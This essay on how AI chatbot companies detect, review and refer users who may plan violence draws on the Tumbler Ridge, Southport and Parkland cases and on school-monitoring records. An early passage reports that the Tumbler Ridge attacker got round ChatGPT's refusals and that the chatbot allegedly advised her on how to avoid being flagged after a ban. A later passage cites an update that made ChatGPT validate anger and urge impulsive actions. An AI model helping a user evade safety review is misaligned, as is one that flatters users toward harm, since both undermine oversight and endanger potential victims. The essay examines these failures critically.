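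In September 2026, Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones, published the first description of what the attacker's two ChatGPT accounts contained. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes his findings, which include long fantasies about mass killing, talk of becoming notorious, and violent images, some of self-harm. On the day of the attack, she asked about the timing of past shootings. ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests, but she got round the refusals. According to Follman, she also told ChatGPT that OpenAI had banned her first account, and it advised her on how to avoid being flagged again.

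If that is right, the user told the model plainly that OpenAI had banned her over violent content, which was the one fact the company's detection system lacked. Nothing suggests that her statement reached a reviewer. Follman told Vennavally-Rao that he had read significant portions of the chat history and spoken to several people who knew about the matter. But The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that his article doesn't describe its sources, and OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including whether its software ever flagged the second account.

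### What the police and hospitals knew

Police and hospitals knew things about Van Rootselaar that OpenAI didn't. The law professor Robert Diab writes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that police had made several mental-health calls to her home and that hospitals had admitted her involuntarily more than once. Police had also seized guns from the household, but the lawful owner, who was not Van Rootselaar, petitioned to get them back.

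Diab uses these facts to argue against a legal duty to report, because the professionals closest to her already knew a great deal about the danger, whereas OpenAI had only her chats. He is right that the chats alone were poor evidence, but that is also the best argument for handing the case to the police. A reviewer in San Francisco couldn't tell whether a user who wrote about shootings had access to a gun, while a police officer in British Columbia could have looked it up. Several days of gun violence scenarios would have given the officer new information about someone with a history of psychiatric crises and firearms in the home.

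A call might not have prevented the attack. Police might have visited, found her calm and left. Diab doesn't say when the guns were returned, so it is unclear whether a call in June 2025 could have influenced that decision. What the police already knew had not been enough to keep guns out of the house.

In March 2026, British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, announced an inquest. It will consider how the killer got the guns, how the province identifies and supports people in crisis, and how online platforms and AI companies share information with police. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* says it will also consider mental health services in remote areas. Two provincial politicians, Larry Neufeld and Claire Rattée, want a full public inquiry as well. Tumbler RidgeLines' *Continued calls for public enquiry* quotes Rattée asking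 why the perpetrator left psychiatric care and why the firearms were returned. Her questions do not concern AI, and the answers may matter more than anything OpenAI did. The families' lawsuits against OpenAI address the company's role.

### OpenAI's first changes

In her letter, sent 16 days after the attack, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, point distressed users to local help, and get better at catching banned users who return. It would also periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. She said mental-health and behavioural experts were already helping with difficult cases, and the company had made its referral criteria more flexible. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

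OpenAI had begun that work before the attack. O'Leary says the company consulted experts "several months ago" and had been changing its referral protocol over the same period. Some of the new criteria may therefore have been in force while the old case was on file, but if so, nobody seems to have applied them to it.

A company that changes its threshold should reopen the cases that fell just short of the old one, starting with those its staff disagreed about. In early March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Solomon that the company would review past cases again, according to Diab.

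### Florida State University

Less is publicly known about ChatGPT's part in the shooting at Florida State University. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six others on the campus in Tallahassee. Police charged a 20-year-old student. OpenAI has said that after the shooting it found an account it believed was his and gave the information to police. News organisations have reported chat records in which the user asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university and when the student union was busiest.

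Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and alleged that ChatGPT had given the gunman significant advice, including about weapons. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged violence. The two sides disagree more about how to characterize the answers than about what ChatGPT wrote. The claim that the answers made a difference to the attack remains an allegation.

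The reported questions resemble those of the woman asking about the county office. A question about busy hours is ordinary on its own but alarming next to one about a shooting at the same place. If the records are accurate, the missed step was connecting the two questions. But the case can't be used to judge human review unless it turns out that someone at OpenAI saw the conversation before the attack.

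### Southport and the three referrals

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and tried to murder eight other children and two adults. The public inquiry into the attack calls him AR. His school had referred him three times to Prevent, the government programme that tries to stop people becoming terrorists.

Police officers screen each referral. If they see a possible terrorism concern, they gather more information and may then send the case to Channel, a scheme in which several agencies plan support together. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025) reports that this screening ruled out 87% of people referred in 2023–24. AR never passed the screening, and the Southport Inquiry (2026) gives the dates and reasons.

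| Referral | What prompted it | Why police closed it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2019 | Carrying a knife with intent to stab, violent online searches, worsening behaviour | No terrorism or extremism concern at that stage; very vulnerable, but other agencies were there to help |
| 1 February 2021 | Instagram posts praising Colonel Gaddafi's Libyan regime | The officer concluded that he hadn't written the posts and that they showed no extremist ideology |
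| 22 April 2021 | Looking at material thought to concern an attack at London Bridge; discussions about the IRA, MI5 and Israel and Palestine | No extreme views; the comments came up in a discussion of current affairs; he was awaiting a specialist school place |

By the time of the second and third decisions, AR had told the counselling service Childline that he wanted to kill another pupil, and had admitted taking a knife to school about ten times. Six days after the first referral, he went back to his old school with a knife and a modified hockey stick, looking for that pupil, and attacked another child instead. A court convicted him before the second referral arrived. Without this history, the two decisions are easy to understand, because many teenagers share odd posts about foreign dictators and a lesson on current affairs will sometimes touch on terrorism.

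The officers handled each report separately. They asked whether the latest one showed a terrorist ideology, and each time it didn't. Nobody asked what the three reports and the assault meant together. In *The Southport Inquiry*, her statement to parliament, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said that officials should have seen the referrals as a cumulative and compounding risk. The language models that Peart and colleagues tested similarly did worse when the signs of distress came one at a time.

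The screening was also too narrow. Mahmood said that police had ruled AR out for lacking a fixed ideology, although the guidance then in force did not support doing so. But the guidance's thresholds were unclear, and officers applied it inconsistently. A chatbot company could make the same mistake if it had separate teams for terrorism, self-harm and threats, and each closed a case on the grounds that it belonged to another team.

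After the first referral, AR told the visiting officers that his school had taken his behaviour and online searches out of context. The school had a record of one day's searches, which showed that he had read about a school shooting and repeatedly looked for pictures of gory injuries. The school never sent this record to counter-terrorism police, who did not chase it up adequately. The inquiry found that the record would have shown he was lying about what he looked at, and concluded that just asking people about their online behaviour may not be enough.

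### A warning with no destination

The Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025) covered only AR's dealings with Prevent. When the government published it, the security minister said police had closed the case "prematurely" and that AR should have gone to a Channel panel, according to FE Week's *Prevent referrals to be routinely escalated*. The regional counter-terrorism police, CTPNW (2025), accepted in their submission to the inquiry that they had missed opportunities in all three referrals.

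The inquiry looked at every agency, and its most important conclusion was that nobody took responsibility for the danger AR posed to others. In December 2019, local police assumed that Prevent was in charge once someone had made a referral. Prevent closed its case partly because other agencies were involved. Forensic mental health services closed theirs in March 2020 without a structured risk assessment. The inquiry called this a "merry-go-round" of referrals, assessments and closures.

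AR's official risk rating fell over the same period. In March 2020, a youth justice worker rated his risk of serious harm as medium, largely because he had no opportunity and an attack didn't seem imminent. She apparently didn't know that he had twice said he meant to use the knives he carried. By December the rating was low, although he had refused many of his appointments and the inquiry found nothing in the next five years to suggest that he had become less dangerous. Officials knew less about him as his rating fell, which shows the danger of treating missing information as evidence of low risk.

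Some handovers failed in ordinary ways. When AR changed schools in March 2022, his old school sent his records to the new one, which didn't open them until after the attack. That same month he went missing, and police found him on a bus with a knife. He told them he had wanted to stab someone and admitted that, at least in the past, he had thought about using poison. The two officers were still on probation and knew very little of his history. They put the incident down to his mental health and did not arrest him. The inquiry concluded that if police had adequately understood his past, they would have arrested him and in all probability searched his home, where they would have found a terrorist manual on his computer and the seeds he had bought to make the poison ricin.

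The inquiry also found that agencies had used AR's autism to excuse his violence. It stressed that autism does not generally make people dangerous, but concluded that it had increased the risk in his case. A reviewer can make a similar error by deciding that a user is mentally ill and therefore someone else's responsibility. A user who needs treatment may also be a danger to others.

The inquiry's first two recommendations were to make a single body responsible for young people who might seriously harm others, and to create a risk assessment tool that schools, police, social workers and health services could share. Tina Irani, a forensic child psychiatrist who gave evidence, wanted a structured tool that was neither purely actuarial nor based on gut feeling, which is close to structured professional judgment. But a new structure may not be enough. Middle East Eye points out that since 2016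 officials had been piloting a scheme called Dovetail for Prevent cases in Lancashire, where AR lived.

In the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026), the government accepted the recommendations addressed to it. It had already tightened oversight of repeat referrals, and a senior officer must now approve closing a case. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026) adds that new guidance explains when to refer people who pose a risk but have no clear ideology. The inquiry's second phase, on people fixated on violence, opened its hearings in September 2026 (Barlow, *Families hope second phase of Southport inquiry will bring change*, 2026) and is due to report in spring 2027. In October, the inquiry heard that councils want guidance so that they don't have to decide whether a violent person is a potential terrorist (Merrick,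 *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance*, 2026).

### Parkland and the FBI tip

The clearest example of a missing handover comes from Parkland, Florida, where a 19-year-old former pupil killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School on 14 February 2018. Forty days earlier, a woman who knew him called the FBI's national tip line. She described his guns, his wish to kill people, his erratic behaviour and his disturbing posts, and said he might attack a school.

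Two days after the shooting, the FBI admitted that its staff had failed to treat the call as a potential threat to life or send it to the Miami office for investigation. The FBI had also received an earlier warning in September 2017, when a man reported a YouTube comment in which someone using the attacker's name wrote that he would become a professional school shooter. Agents interviewed the man but couldn't identify the comment's author, and closed the inquiry. The person who took the January call found this earlier report and discussed the matter with a supervisor, but the FBI took no further action on the call.

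The January caller gave the man's identity, which agents had lacked in the autumn, and described his weapons and the kind of attack he might carry out. Staff did not need to spot an obscure clue or make a clever inference. The FBI's own rules required them to pass the call on, so the threshold was not at fault.

Local agencies had also received warnings. In its first report, published in January 2019, a Florida state commission found that at least 30 people had known of troubling behaviour that they either didn't report or reported to someone who failed to act. It also criticised how the school had handled its 2016 threat assessment of him. In November 2017, a caller told the county sheriff's office that he collected weapons and could be a school shooter in the making. The deputy wrote no report and, because the young man had moved to a neighbouring county, left it to the caller to pass the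 warning on there.

A chatbot company faces the same risk even after it refers a case. Whoever receives the referral has to recognise that the message matters, identify the user and connect the case with earlier reports.

### The effect of knowing the outcome

All these reviews began after the attacks, and knowing the outcome influences how people read the evidence. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, participants read about little-known events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were told how an event had ended rated that ending as more likely than the other participants did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know.

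Sir Adrian Fulford, who chairs the Southport Inquiry, said he put "the so called benefits of hindsight" out of his mind when reaching his conclusions, according to The Lead's *Victims at the heart of a damning inquiry*. Fischhoff's results give reason to doubt that anyone can do this by trying. The inquiry's chronology runs to about fifty pages and combines files from police, schools, hospitals and social workers. No official had anything like it when deciding what to do, which is the inquiry's main criticism of the agencies. But the combined record also makes AR look more obviously dangerous to a reader than he did to any one agency.

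A better safeguard is to ask whether a decision would have looked wrong to someone who didn't know what came next. The FBI's handling of the Parkland case clearly would have, because its staff broke their own rules. A school should open a new pupil's safeguarding file even if he turns out to be harmless. The police decision after the bus incident would also have looked wrong, since a youth who carries a knife and says he wanted to stab someone has given police ample reason to act.

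The first Prevent referral probably passes too. Anderson found that an assessor had recommended gathering more information but that this never happened, and he believes it should have. On 4 December 2019, a week before the hockey stick attack, school staff also warned a police officer by email that AR might fall through the cracks and that there was "potential for a serious incident". But Anderson is careful about blaming individuals, and says that officers' decisions should be judged by the standards and guidance they had.

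OpenAI's decision is harder to judge. By the company's account, its reviewers applied the threshold they had. Some of their colleagues disagreed, so the danger was visible before the attack. How much weight their warning deserves depends on how often OpenAI's staff argue for calling the police about someone who then harms nobody, and the public doesn't know that. The managers' decision looks ordinary if this happens every week, but ignoring the warning was a serious mistake if it happened only twice that year.

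### Similar cases without an attack

The same question applies to Southport. Police screened out nearly nine in ten referrals to Prevent in 2023–24, and hardly any of those people will have gone on to kill. *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026), by the Children's Commissioner for England, reports that at least 65% of referrals of children by schools and colleges were returned to education. The commissioner presents this as a failure, and it may be one if the children then got no help, but it isn't evidence that they were dangerous.

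The campaign group Prevent Watch, a critic of Prevent, rejects the idea that AR's three referrals should have led to Channel. Its article on the *Prevent Learning Review* calls the review's recommendations misleading and notes that Channel panels consider only about 10% of referrals. The objection has some force against a rule that sends everyone with three referrals to a counter-terrorism scheme, because a nervous school could make three referrals about a harmless boy. It is a much weaker argument against reading the three files together, which takes an officer an hour and may equally well show that the boy is harmless.

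Lowering a threshold adds more work, because it brings in new cases. In August, CNA's *UK reports record numbers referred to anti-radicalisation scheme* (2026) reported that the number of people referred to Prevent reached a record last year. If the number of assessors stays the same, each case gets less attention, and they could miss another case like AR's. OpenAI's new criteria carry the same risk for the police who receive its referrals.

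Getting past the threshold isn't enough to prevent an attack. Anderson also reviewed the case of Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the member of parliament Sir David Amess in 2021. Ali's school had referred him to Prevent in 2014, and at first the system worked as intended. Police passed the case on, and a Channel panel assigned him a mentor. Ali met the mentor once and concealed his beliefs, and the further meetings police had commissioned never took place. Anderson concluded that even without these errors, nobody could be sure that Prevent would have recognised how radicalised Ali was, let alone stopped a murder years later.

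The Southport Inquiry's claims about what would have prevented the attack are more believable when they concern events closer to it. AR's parents learned in the week before the attack that he was collecting weapons and still meant to carry one out. The inquiry found that he would not have been free to attack if they had reported this. The agencies' failures went back to 2019, and the inquiry said only that proper arrangements and resources would have made prevention "highly likely". Even that may be too confident, given that the plan for Ali gradually lapsed.

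A company can correct for hindsight more easily than a public inquiry can, because it also holds the harmless cases. OpenAI could take the Van Rootselaar conversations it flagged in June 2025, remove identifying details, and mix them with those of 50 other users it banned for violent content around the same time. Reviewers who didn't recognise the case would then decide which of the 51 users to refer under the new criteria. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today would be more informative if the reviewers chose Van Rootselaar and two others than if they chose her and 40 others, which would mainly show that OpenAI now refers most people it bans for violence.

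OpenAI won't know what happened to all 50, but an attack on a school would make the news. Altman's promised review of old cases could supply the material. According to Mahmood, the Home Office and counter-terrorism police have already reviewed their own old cases since the Southport attack and reassessed people whose risk might have changed. Publishing how many cases needed further action, and how many had been closed correctly, would show how unusual AR's case was.

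## Records of AI and school monitoring in use

Reviews of missed attacks study the cases with the worst outcomes. A company's operating records also cover ordinary cases, so they could show how often its suspicions are right. Chatbot companies have published few such records. American schools have monitored pupils' accounts for longer, and journalists have obtained some of the schools' records.

### From a flag to a referral

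OpenAI's reviewers can dismiss a flagged conversation, escalate it or ban the user. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that a ban can also cover the user's other accounts.

A user can appeal against a ban and supply information missing from the transcript. A novelist, for example, can send in her manuscript. OpenAI describes no equivalent for a user it has reported to the police, and that user may not learn of the report until an officer comes to the door.

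Investigators assess the most serious cases against unpublished criteria. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it "may" report an imminent threat to the police, and in April 2026 that it does. The user need not have stated a target, means or time before OpenAI reports them, but the risk must be imminent. The woman asking about the county office has given no date and is still finding out how long it takes to buy a gun, so investigators could find her questions worrying and still decide not to call the police.

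OpenAI treats suicidal users differently from users who threaten others. In 2025, it did not report suicidal users to the police, out of respect for their privacy. ChatGPT directs them to crisis lines, and OpenAI may notify the parents of a teenager in acute distress if the family has linked its accounts. But a person can move from one group to the other overnight, as the 15-year-old in the Secret Service's school study did.

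Other companies' published material is hard to compare with this. Google's general policy on government requests allows it to disclose data when it reasonably believes that doing so could prevent a death or serious physical harm. The policy covers responses to officials in an emergency and doesn't set a threshold for contacting the police unprompted about a user of Gemini, Google's chatbot. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has published counts of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. These provide a rough check on wrongful bans but don't show when Anthropic would go to the police.

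### Measures short of a referral

The measures OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026, such as ending chats in which someone is fixating on violence, are meant to take effect earlier. The company describes them as automated, so presumably no reviewer has to approve ending a chat or pausing an account.

Ending a chat is far less serious for a harmless user than a police visit, and it prevents a long conversation from making the model less cautious, which OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 can happen. But it leaves no chance to ask the user a question, and a frightened stalking victim who keeps bringing up the same man could lose help when she needs it. Neither invented user would obviously trigger the rule, since the tenant has had only one outburst and the woman has expressed no interest in violence.

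ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks. It won't reconstruct an attack, including which weapons the attacker used and how he got them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. People can still ask how attacks affected victims and how to spot warning signs, Constantin reported. The restriction targets something some attackers do, since about a fifth of the shooters in the FBI's study had looked into earlier attacks. It applies regardless of the user's age or reason for asking, so nobody has to judge the user. But it also withholds details that historians, journalists and people learning threat assessment may need.

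Another rule does depend on judging the user. If the user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will answer more cautiously on subjects that someone could misuse. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't define these signs and is still working on how to recognise them reliably.

OpenAI is also working to apply the stricter limits to anyone its software classifies as a teenager, even if that person shows no warning signs. It has given no figures for how many adults the software misclassifies. Those adults can confirm their age through an outside company, Persona, but someone who only wanted one answer may not bother.

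Parents are a possible alternative to the police. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on similar alerts for paused accounts. A parent may know whether there is a gun in the house, which a reviewer can't find out from a transcript. But the alert could make matters worse if the parent is the person the teenager wants to hurt.

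### The reviewers' workload

In 2025, OpenAI described its reviewers as a small team. According to the headline of a Pulitzer Center article about their backlog, the team reads the darkest chats too late to help. Even a reviewer who judges every case correctly can't prevent an attack if the case reaches her after it has happened.

Even a small shortage of staff can produce long delays. If the software flags 10,000 conversations a day and reviewers read 9,000, then 30,000 will be waiting after 30 days. A new one will wait more than three days if staff read them in order. The company can put the most alarming conversations first, but then the polite ones wait longest. Reviewers would see the tenant's threat in capitals quickly, but they might not reach the woman's questions until after her visit to the county office.

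### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made an average of just over two referrals a day to law enforcement between July and September 2026. If a billion people used ChatGPT in that period, the company reported about one in five million of them.

Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say in the announcement which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. OpenAI also wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". That may be true, but the total isn't evidence of it, because the total would also rise if OpenAI reported more harmless users.

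OpenAI publishes more detail about requests from governments. The figures below are from its report for the second half of 2025 and its *Trust & transparency* page, which covers the first half of 2026.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure, July–December 2025 | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data other than content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
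| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Based on the 2025 figures, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of requests for content but only one of ten emergency requests. Nobody can calculate a similar rate for violence referrals, because OpenAI hasn't published how many cases its investigators considered but didn't refer.

The table also suggests that OpenAI usually contacts the authorities first when a user may be dangerous. Governments made 28 emergency requests in six months, whereas OpenAI made over 200 referrals in three months. The periods differ, and some emergency requests may concern missing people or suicide, but the gap is large. OpenAI's threshold for making a referral therefore probably matters more to most users than its rules for answering police requests.

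OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026, about 300 times the rate of its violence referrals. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material they find, and software can match a known image to its digital fingerprint. Software can't detect an intention to kill someone by this kind of matching, so OpenAI's experience with child safety may be of limited use in detecting planned violence.

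OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months. It will describe how the company detects and investigates violence and include anonymised examples and "relevant data". Outsiders could learn a lot from the examples about how OpenAI distinguishes between cases. The examples won't be evidence of accuracy if the company chooses them, because it can pick the cases that went well.

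### The numbers needed to judge accuracy

A useful report would follow cases through every stage, including the ones that ended in no action.

| Question | What OpenAI would have to count |
|---|---|
| How often are referrals justified? | Referrals in which the police found evidence of a plan outside the chat, as a share of those they followed up |
| How often do reviewers dismiss a dangerous user? | Dismissed cases that a second reviewer, unaware of the first decision, would have sent on |
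| How often does the software miss one? | Conversations in a sample of unflagged ones that meet the company's own criteria for review |
| How quickly does the company act? | The time from the message to the first human review, and from there to the referral |
| How often do harmless users pay for a mistake? | Bans that OpenAI reversed on appeal, and referrals that led to a search or detention but no evidence of danger |

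The software's misses are the hardest to count. Suppose OpenAI checked 10,000 randomly chosen users whom the software had never flagged and found nobody who met its referral criteria. By a standard statistical rule, it could be 95% confident that the true rate among unflagged users was below about 3 in 10,000. Among a billion users, that could still mean up to about 300,000 missed cases. To rule out more than 1,000 missed cases, OpenAI would have to check about three million people and find none.

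Sampling conversations that fell just short of the software's threshold would be more efficient, because missed cases should be more common there. It would not find planners whose questions looked entirely innocent. To study those cases, the company could start with people charged over an attack or a plot and check whether they had accounts, as it did after the Florida State University shooting. If its software had flagged 12 of 20 such users, the estimated sensitivity would be 60%, but with so few cases the true figure could be from about 36% to 81%. Some of the other eight might have used ChatGPT only for homework, and no reviewer could have identified them from those conversations.

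To learn the outcomes of its referrals, OpenAI would need the police to report back. Police forces in dozens of countries won't all do so, and those that reply may be the ones that made an arrest. OpenAI should therefore publish how many outcomes it doesn't know. If it made 200 referrals, heard back about 50, and learned that police had found evidence of a plan in 30 of those, the rate would be 60% of the known outcomes but 15% of all referrals.

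### Two referrals in the news

According to Rijo, OpenAI supported its claim about disrupted plots with links to two news reports. One is about the Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son, an accusation his lawyer denies. The farmer allegedly discussed the plans with ChatGPT over two months. The FBI passed OpenAI's information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer left custody on 13 August, after 54 days, with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son.

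This case can't be one of the 200. An arrest 54 days before 13 August would have been around 20 June, so OpenAI must have referred him before the third quarter began. The case can illustrate how a referral works, but it isn't evidence of the quality of the referrals in the published total.

The lawyer also argues that investigators received only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they lacked important context. A sentence about killing a child means something different if the chatbot had just asked the user to continue a story than if it had asked how his day went. The replies would also show whether the chatbot had discouraged him or gone along with him. A company that refers someone to the police should normally include enough of both sides for them to understand the exchange, even though this means disclosing more of a private conversation.

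The second report, by the Florida television station WPBF, is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach. Cyberstalking can be easier to check than a plan that exists only in a chat, because stalkers often contact their victims. A victim who has kept the messages can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the chatbot company's interpretation.

An arrest shows that the police took a referral seriously, not that the referral was correct. Even a conviction may add little if the offence consists of the words themselves, because a conviction for making a threat establishes only that the user made it, which the company already knew from the transcript. A weapon bought for the purpose, a route to the victim's house or a notebook with a date in it would be much better evidence that the user also posed a threat.

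### False alarms in schools

Gaggle, an American company, sells software that scans what pupils write and store in their school accounts. Its staff check what the software flags and alert the school if the material seems serious. In August 2025 the Associated Press reported, from records it obtained from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, that Gaggle had alerted the district to about 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be false alarms, more than 200 of which came from homework.

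That leaves about 400 alerts that the district considered real. This is a much higher share than you would expect from a search for future attackers, because Gaggle also looks for far more common problems, such as self-harm, drugs and bullying. A school could find 400 pupils who needed help without finding one who was planning an attack. The Lawrence figures therefore aren't an estimate of how many of OpenAI's referrals are mistaken. They do show that many harmless cases can get past human reviewers who have the text but don't know the pupil or the assignment.

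The harm from a false alarm depends on what the school does next. The Associated Press described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose classmates had teased her by calling her Mexican because of her tan. She replied in an online chat with a joke about killing Mexicans, and Gaggle's software detected it. Police arrested her that morning. Her mother said that officers interrogated and strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and 20 days at an alternative school.

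Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the system as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as a teachable moment. He has a point, because any reasonable filter would have flagged the girl's words. A Virginia school team would have started by asking her and her friends what she meant, and would probably have classified the remark as transient within an hour. But a 2023 Tennessee law required schools to report threats of mass violence to the police immediately. A supplier that knows its customers have this duty shares some responsibility for the arrest.

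The Associated Press reported that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the state's mental health law. That is about one for every seven alerts. Hospitalisation may have saved some of these children's lives and may have taught others never to write down how they feel, but the totals don't show how often either happened.

Schools bought these systems with little evidence about their effects. In 2023, Ayer and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined software that monitors pupils for suicide risk. School staff told them about pupils nobody would otherwise have identified, but the researchers found hardly any studies of whether the software made pupils safer. The staff's accounts are good reason to think that monitoring sometimes helps, but they can't show whether it helps more often than it harms,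 because the software sends no alert when a pupil stops confiding in anyone.

Unlike a chatbot company, a school can ask a teacher whether a pupil was writing a story. If two-thirds of school alerts are false alarms even with that advantage, a company that scans the private conversations of adults in every country should expect many false alarms before its last stage of review. OpenAI could measure whether that stage removes them, but it can't learn this from schools.

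### Plots that would have failed anyway

If OpenAI did publish the outcomes, and police had found a weapon and a written plan in 50 of the 200 cases, that would be strong evidence that its investigators can recognise danger. It would not mean that the company had prevented 50 attacks. Some of the users would have lost their nerve anyway, and relatives would have reported others to the police. A few might still attack later despite the police visit.

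A lack of violence after a referral to police doesn't prove the referral was wrong, since the police visit may have prevented violence. Evidence of whether the referral was right has to come from what the police found when they arrived and from comparisons with similar users whom the company handled differently.

OpenAI plans to introduce the October safeguards gradually, which gives it a chance to test milder measures by assigning them to users at random. It couldn't ethically decide at random whether to report an imminent attack. When a user seems to be fixating on violence but shows no sign of planning an attack, ChatGPT could end the chat for half of such users and ask the other half what is going on. The company could then compare how many returned to the subject, how many opened new accounts and how many accepted help. All of these outcomes are imperfect measures, because a user who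 never mentions violence to ChatGPT again may have calmed down or taken the conversation to another company's chatbot.

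## Arguments about what an AI system should do

Whether ChatGPT should end a worrying chat or ask the user a question depends partly on how closely its position resembles a threat assessor's.

### A human assessor and a model

A human assessor can check what people say, as London's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre (FTAC) did with the man who emailed about phone masts. A chatbot normally can't look up the tenant's record, ring his brother or see whether he has parked outside the landlord's house. The analogy between threat assessment and AI triage is weakest here, because structured methods are designed for assessors who can fill in most of the list. A model can use a list to identify missing information, but it has too little evidence to conclude that a user is dangerous or safe.

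The model's advantage is that it can ask the tenant what he means seconds after he types the threat, with almost no effort, whereas a school team interviews a pupil after somebody has reported him. The tenant may have told nobody else. Bélisle-Pipon points out in *Danger was flagged, but not reported* that users routinely disclose fears and violent thoughts to chatbots because chats are private and companies design chatbots to be accommodating. This strengthens the analogy with the interview, the part of an assessment that a chatbot can come closest to carrying out.

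An interviewer who is too accommodating can do harm. Nunnelley (2026), in *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge*, recalls OpenAI's admission that one update had made ChatGPT validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. It would be unacceptable for a threat assessor to tell an angry tenant that his landlord deserved to be hurt.

Threat assessors also don't usually have to decide whether to answer the person's practical questions. A chatbot does, because the woman asking about the county office wants information from it. It can withhold that information, a means of prevention that most assessors lack. Threat assessment research offers little guidance on which questions to answer.

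A nurse who misjudges a patient makes one mistake, but a model that misjudges one kind of request can repeat the mistake in thousands of similar chats. Testing a model before release is therefore more important than testing any single assessor. A company can also correct the model everywhere at once, which no hospital can do with its nurses.

Finally, the tenant came to the chatbot for help or to let off steam, and he hasn't agreed to an assessment. Nunnelley explains that clinicians deciding whether to report a patient also have duties to protect privacy, act in the patient's interest, meet a standard of care and obtain informed consent. Those duties help make it safe for patients to confide in clinicians, and none of the duties applies to a chatbot. At the least, a chatbot that asks about violence should say why it is asking and not promise secrecy. Some people planning an attack would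 then say less, but a company that promised secrecy and later called the police would be deceiving its users.

### One conversation judged twice

The following example is an illustration, not a validated instrument. Its list draws on factors that threat assessors use, but the points at which the reply changes are a matter of judgment.

A third invented user has lost his job at a garden centre. Over nine days, he sends a chatbot six messages in one conversation. He first asks for help with his appeal and says his manager lied about him. Next he asks how to get to sleep, because he goes over the dismissal every night. In the third message, he asks whether he can collect his things, and adds that the manager locks up alone on Thursdays. Then he asks about the licence for a hunting rifle he inherited from his father. In the fifth message, he says that his appeal has failed, that he needs a home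 for his dog by Thursday, and that nothing matters after that. Finally he asks whether the garden centre's cameras cover the staff car park.

A model that judges each message separately has a good reason to answer nearly all of them. People who lose their jobs often need help with an appeal or with sleep, and anyone who inherits a rifle ought to ask about the licence. The fifth message suggests despair, so the model would probably add a crisis line number. The sixth could come from someone whose car has been scratched, and the model might tell them how to find the answer.

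A model that keeps a short list would have the following in front of it by the end.

| Item | What the six messages show |
|---|---|
| Grievance | The dismissal and the manager's alleged lie, which he thinks about every night |
| Target | The manager |
| Movement from feeling to practical steps | He mentions when the manager is alone, then asks about cameras |
| Access to means | A rifle, if he has it at home |
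| Despair | The appeal has failed and nothing matters after Thursday |
| Protective factors | He tried a lawful appeal and cares for a dog, but the appeal is over and he is giving up the dog |
| Unknown | Any earlier violence, whether he drinks, where the rifle is, and who else knows how he feels |

After two messages, the list contains only a grievance and a possible target. Many people who have just lost a job have both, so the model simply answers.

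The third message is ambiguous, because he would know the manager's routine from working there. The model explains how to collect his things and asks what he expects to happen when they meet. He says he only wants his boots back. When he mentions the rifle, the model refers him to the licensing authority and asks directly whether he has thought about hurting the manager or himself. He ignores the question.

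After the fifth message, the model gives him no more information about the manager, the site or the rifle. It offers a crisis line and asks who could stay with him and whether someone else could keep the gun for now. It also helps with the dog, because refusing would achieve nothing and a relative who takes the dog might notice the state he is in. When he asks about cameras, it declines to answer, repeats the offer of help and flags the conversation for human review. A cautious company could reasonably flag it one message earlier, because Thursday may be close.

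He might instead have said that he was starting a job abroad on Thursday, couldn't take the dog and was selling the rifle to a dealer. The model would then have had much less reason for concern, although he would still have to explain the cameras. A reviewer should record such answers as his own unverified account.

The list works less well for the woman asking about the county office. She has expressed no grievance or despair and named no target, so she would score lower than most people who have been sacked if the model gave a point for each item. Like the checklist for school teams, this list isn't meant to be added up. Several practical questions about one building, followed by one about buying a gun, are enough reason to ask what she is preparing for. The model could tell her where to find the public rules on gun purchases, decline to discuss the guards, and flag the conversation if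 she gave no plausible reason.

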